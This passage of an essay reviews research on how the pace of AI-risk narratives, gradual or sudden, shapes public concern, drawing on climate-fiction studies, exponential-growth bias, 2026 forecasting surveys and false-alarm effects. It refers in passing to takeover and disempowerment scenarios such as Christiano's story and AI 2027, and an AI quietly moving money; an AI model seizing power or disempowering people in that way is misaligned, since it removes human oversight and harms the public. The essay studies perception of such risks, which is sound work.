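Of the three dates, only 2060 clearly increased worry by itself. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports the researchers' guess that this forecast seemed more credible than claims of imminent disruption. The result may also be due to chance. Even if none of the dates had any effect, there would be roughly a one in seven chance of at least one passing the usual test of significance.

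The experiment counts against the common assumption that people will demand action once they hear that AI is coming soon. It provides much less evidence about how people respond to gradual or sudden progress, because either could bring AI soon. People might also react differently now. In March 2024, it was easy and right to dismiss the claim that AI would replace teachers and nurses within two years.

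A direct test wouldn't be hard to design. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which AI experts read one of four randomly assigned texts, including a vivid scenario of the near future and an ordinary news article about AI. Researchers could do the same with the two versions of the Larkfield story, as long as both were equally long and well written and had the same ending. Both versions would also need the same subject matter, because gradual stories are more often about jobs and sudden ones about extinction. If readers reacted differently to *Gradual Disempowerment* and *Terminator 2*, for example, pace might not be the reason.

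### Borrowing from climate research

Researchers have studied the pace of change more closely in fiction about climate change. In *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 disaster film, a new ice age arrives within days, which real climate change can't do. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans after its release and found that people who had seen it were more worried about global warming than people who hadn't, and were more likely to picture the climate as a system that can suddenly tip past a threshold. Some people had feared that such an implausible film would instead make viewers take the subject less seriously.

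That second finding comes closest to showing that a story about sudden change makes people expect sudden change, but people who chose to see the film may already have differed from those who didn't. Most Americans never saw it, so even a real effect on viewers couldn't have moved national opinion much. Nobody made a slower-paced version with the same budget, so we can't tell whether any effect came from the pace, the subject or striking images such as the frozen Statue of Liberty.

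Slow change poses a different problem, because people can stop remarking on it. A 2019 study by Frances Moore and colleagues looked for comments about the weather in more than two billion Twitter posts. People remarked on unusual temperatures at first but stopped after a few years of them. Their idea of normal weather seemed to depend on roughly the previous two to eight years. The temperatures still made their posts gloomier, so people had not got used to the weather even though they no longer found it worth mentioning.

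If people adjust to AI at anything like that speed, they could live through an enormous change without seeing it as one. Suppose AI doubles in ability every year on some scale, and someone compares today's AI with what she remembers from two years ago. She will always see a fourfold improvement, whether AI is writing her emails or running the company she works for. This is a guess based on how people adjust to weather, and new AI models get publicity that unusually warm months don't. But people are already unimpressed by programs that would have amazed them in 2021.

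Grace Liu and colleagues published experiments in 2025 that suggest why gradual change seems less serious. They showed some people a town's winter temperatures over many years and others a record of whether the local lake had frozen each winter. Both records reflected equivalent warming, but people who saw the lake record judged the effect of climate change on the town to be about 0.4 standard deviations greater. The researchers think the yes-or-no record creates an illusion of a sudden shift because people see a period when the lake froze most winters, followed by one when it mostly didn't.

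AI progress can often be shown with either kind of record. An analyst can plot a time horizon that rises smoothly, or list the years in which AI could and couldn't win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If the lake result carries over, the list will worry people more. It will also tend to make them think that progress jumped when it didn't, much as all-or-nothing test scores do. This is a problem for writers who want to show that the change is both important and gradual, because a list that conveys its importance can mislead readers about its pace.

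### How fast people expect AI to advance

In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people series of numbers that grew by a constant factor and asked them to extend the series without calculating. The answers were far too low. It wasn't unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the public's poor grasp of exponential growth makes *AI 2027* feel unrealistic and so easier to dismiss. They didn't test this, and the link is weaker than it looks, because readers don't have to calculate the growth themselves when a scenario describes what AI can do in each month. They may still find the description hard to believe, but some will have better reasons than a poor grasp of exponential growth, such as expecting chips or data to run short.

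The bias may be clearer in forecasts. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which was 1.5 hours when the survey began. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions. The table gives doubling times calculated from the median answers, counting to the end of each year.

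| | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Implied doubling time during 2026 | 8 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| Even chance of an eight-hour horizon by | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Implied doubling time after 2026 | About 8 years | About 3 years | About 20 months |

All three groups expected nearly the same progress in 2026, followed by a sharp slowdown. If the horizon kept doubling every eight months, as the public's first answer implies, it would reach eight hours around the end of 2027, ten years earlier than the public predicted. Some respondents may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, and the medians for different questions may reflect different people's answers. But people who foresee the next step of an exponential curve and underestimate later steps would give answers like these.

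Other polls also suggest that the public expects powerful AI late, if at all. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) reports a 2024 survey of 1,026 people in Sweden in which only 28.4% expected AGI, and they put it more than twenty years away. Many Americans are still unhappy with the current pace. TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reports that 64% also think AI won't benefit everybody. People can want AI to slow down because they worry about their jobs, even if they think superintelligence is decades away.

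### Waiting for a machine to wake up

Many people seem to worry about AI without believing it could become conscious, which is evidence against the criticism sometimes made of films like *Terminator 2* that they teach people to ignore AI until a machine becomes conscious. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) cites a study in which 44% of people said AI could never have feelings, 31% were unsure and 25% thought it possible. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI. Even if that 60% included everyone who thought AI could have feelings, another 35% of people would be worried without believing this. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different surveys.

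Experiments don't support the claim that dramatic stories make people less concerned about real risks. Headlines about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe, and *The Day After Tomorrow*, a film about an impossibly sudden ice age, seems to have made its viewers more worried about the climate. A narrower claim, which nobody seems to have tested, could still be true. People who expect danger to look like Skynet might fail to recognise it in an ordinary program that moves money between accounts and shows no sign of having a mind.

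### Lulled by a slow story

The weather research gives little support to the opposite claim, that gradual stories make people complacent. It suggests that people can fail to notice gradual change as they live through it, but a reader can cover thirty years of a story in an evening and still remember the beginning at the end. In Christiano's story about going out with a whimper, the characters can't agree that anything is wrong, but the reader can see that something is.

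A gradual story could still reassure people if they concluded from it that there will always be time to react. Whether they do probably depends more on the ending than on the pace. A slow story in which hospitals find and fix their mistakes is likely to comfort readers, unlike one in which the government gradually stops needing its citizens. This is a common-sense argument that an experiment might prove wrong.

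### When the date passes

Stories that put a date on catastrophe could also lead people to dismiss later warnings if the date passes uneventfully. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported in 2009 that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas with a higher rate of false alarms, presumably because residents had learned to ignore the sirens. But tornado warnings come far more often than dated predictions of an AI catastrophe, so one missed date may do less damage.

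When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, how much trust the forecaster should lose depends on how likely she said it was. Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be reliable or an alarmist whose predicted disasters have only a 2% chance of happening. If she gave a disaster a 20% chance and it doesn't happen, his confidence that she is reliable should fall from 50% to about 45%. If she gave it a 90% chance, his confidence should fall to about 9%.

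Readers often take a story about what could happen as a prediction of what will. *AI 2027* gave its pace about a one in five chance, but its title includes a year and no probability. When the forecasters later pushed back their timelines, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 ran a headline saying that AI would no longer destroy the world soon. A reader who saw only the title and that headline could reasonably conclude that the forecasters had been wrong and had admitted it.

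Gradual stories are somewhat safer in this respect if they contain dates, because readers can check the early steps, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did with *AI 2027*. Readers can't check a story early if nothing visible happens in it until the end.

Christiano's warning of a takeover could lose credibility in the same way. Even if his estimate is right, there is roughly a nine in ten chance that no takeover will happen by November 2027, and some people will then call the warning a false alarm.
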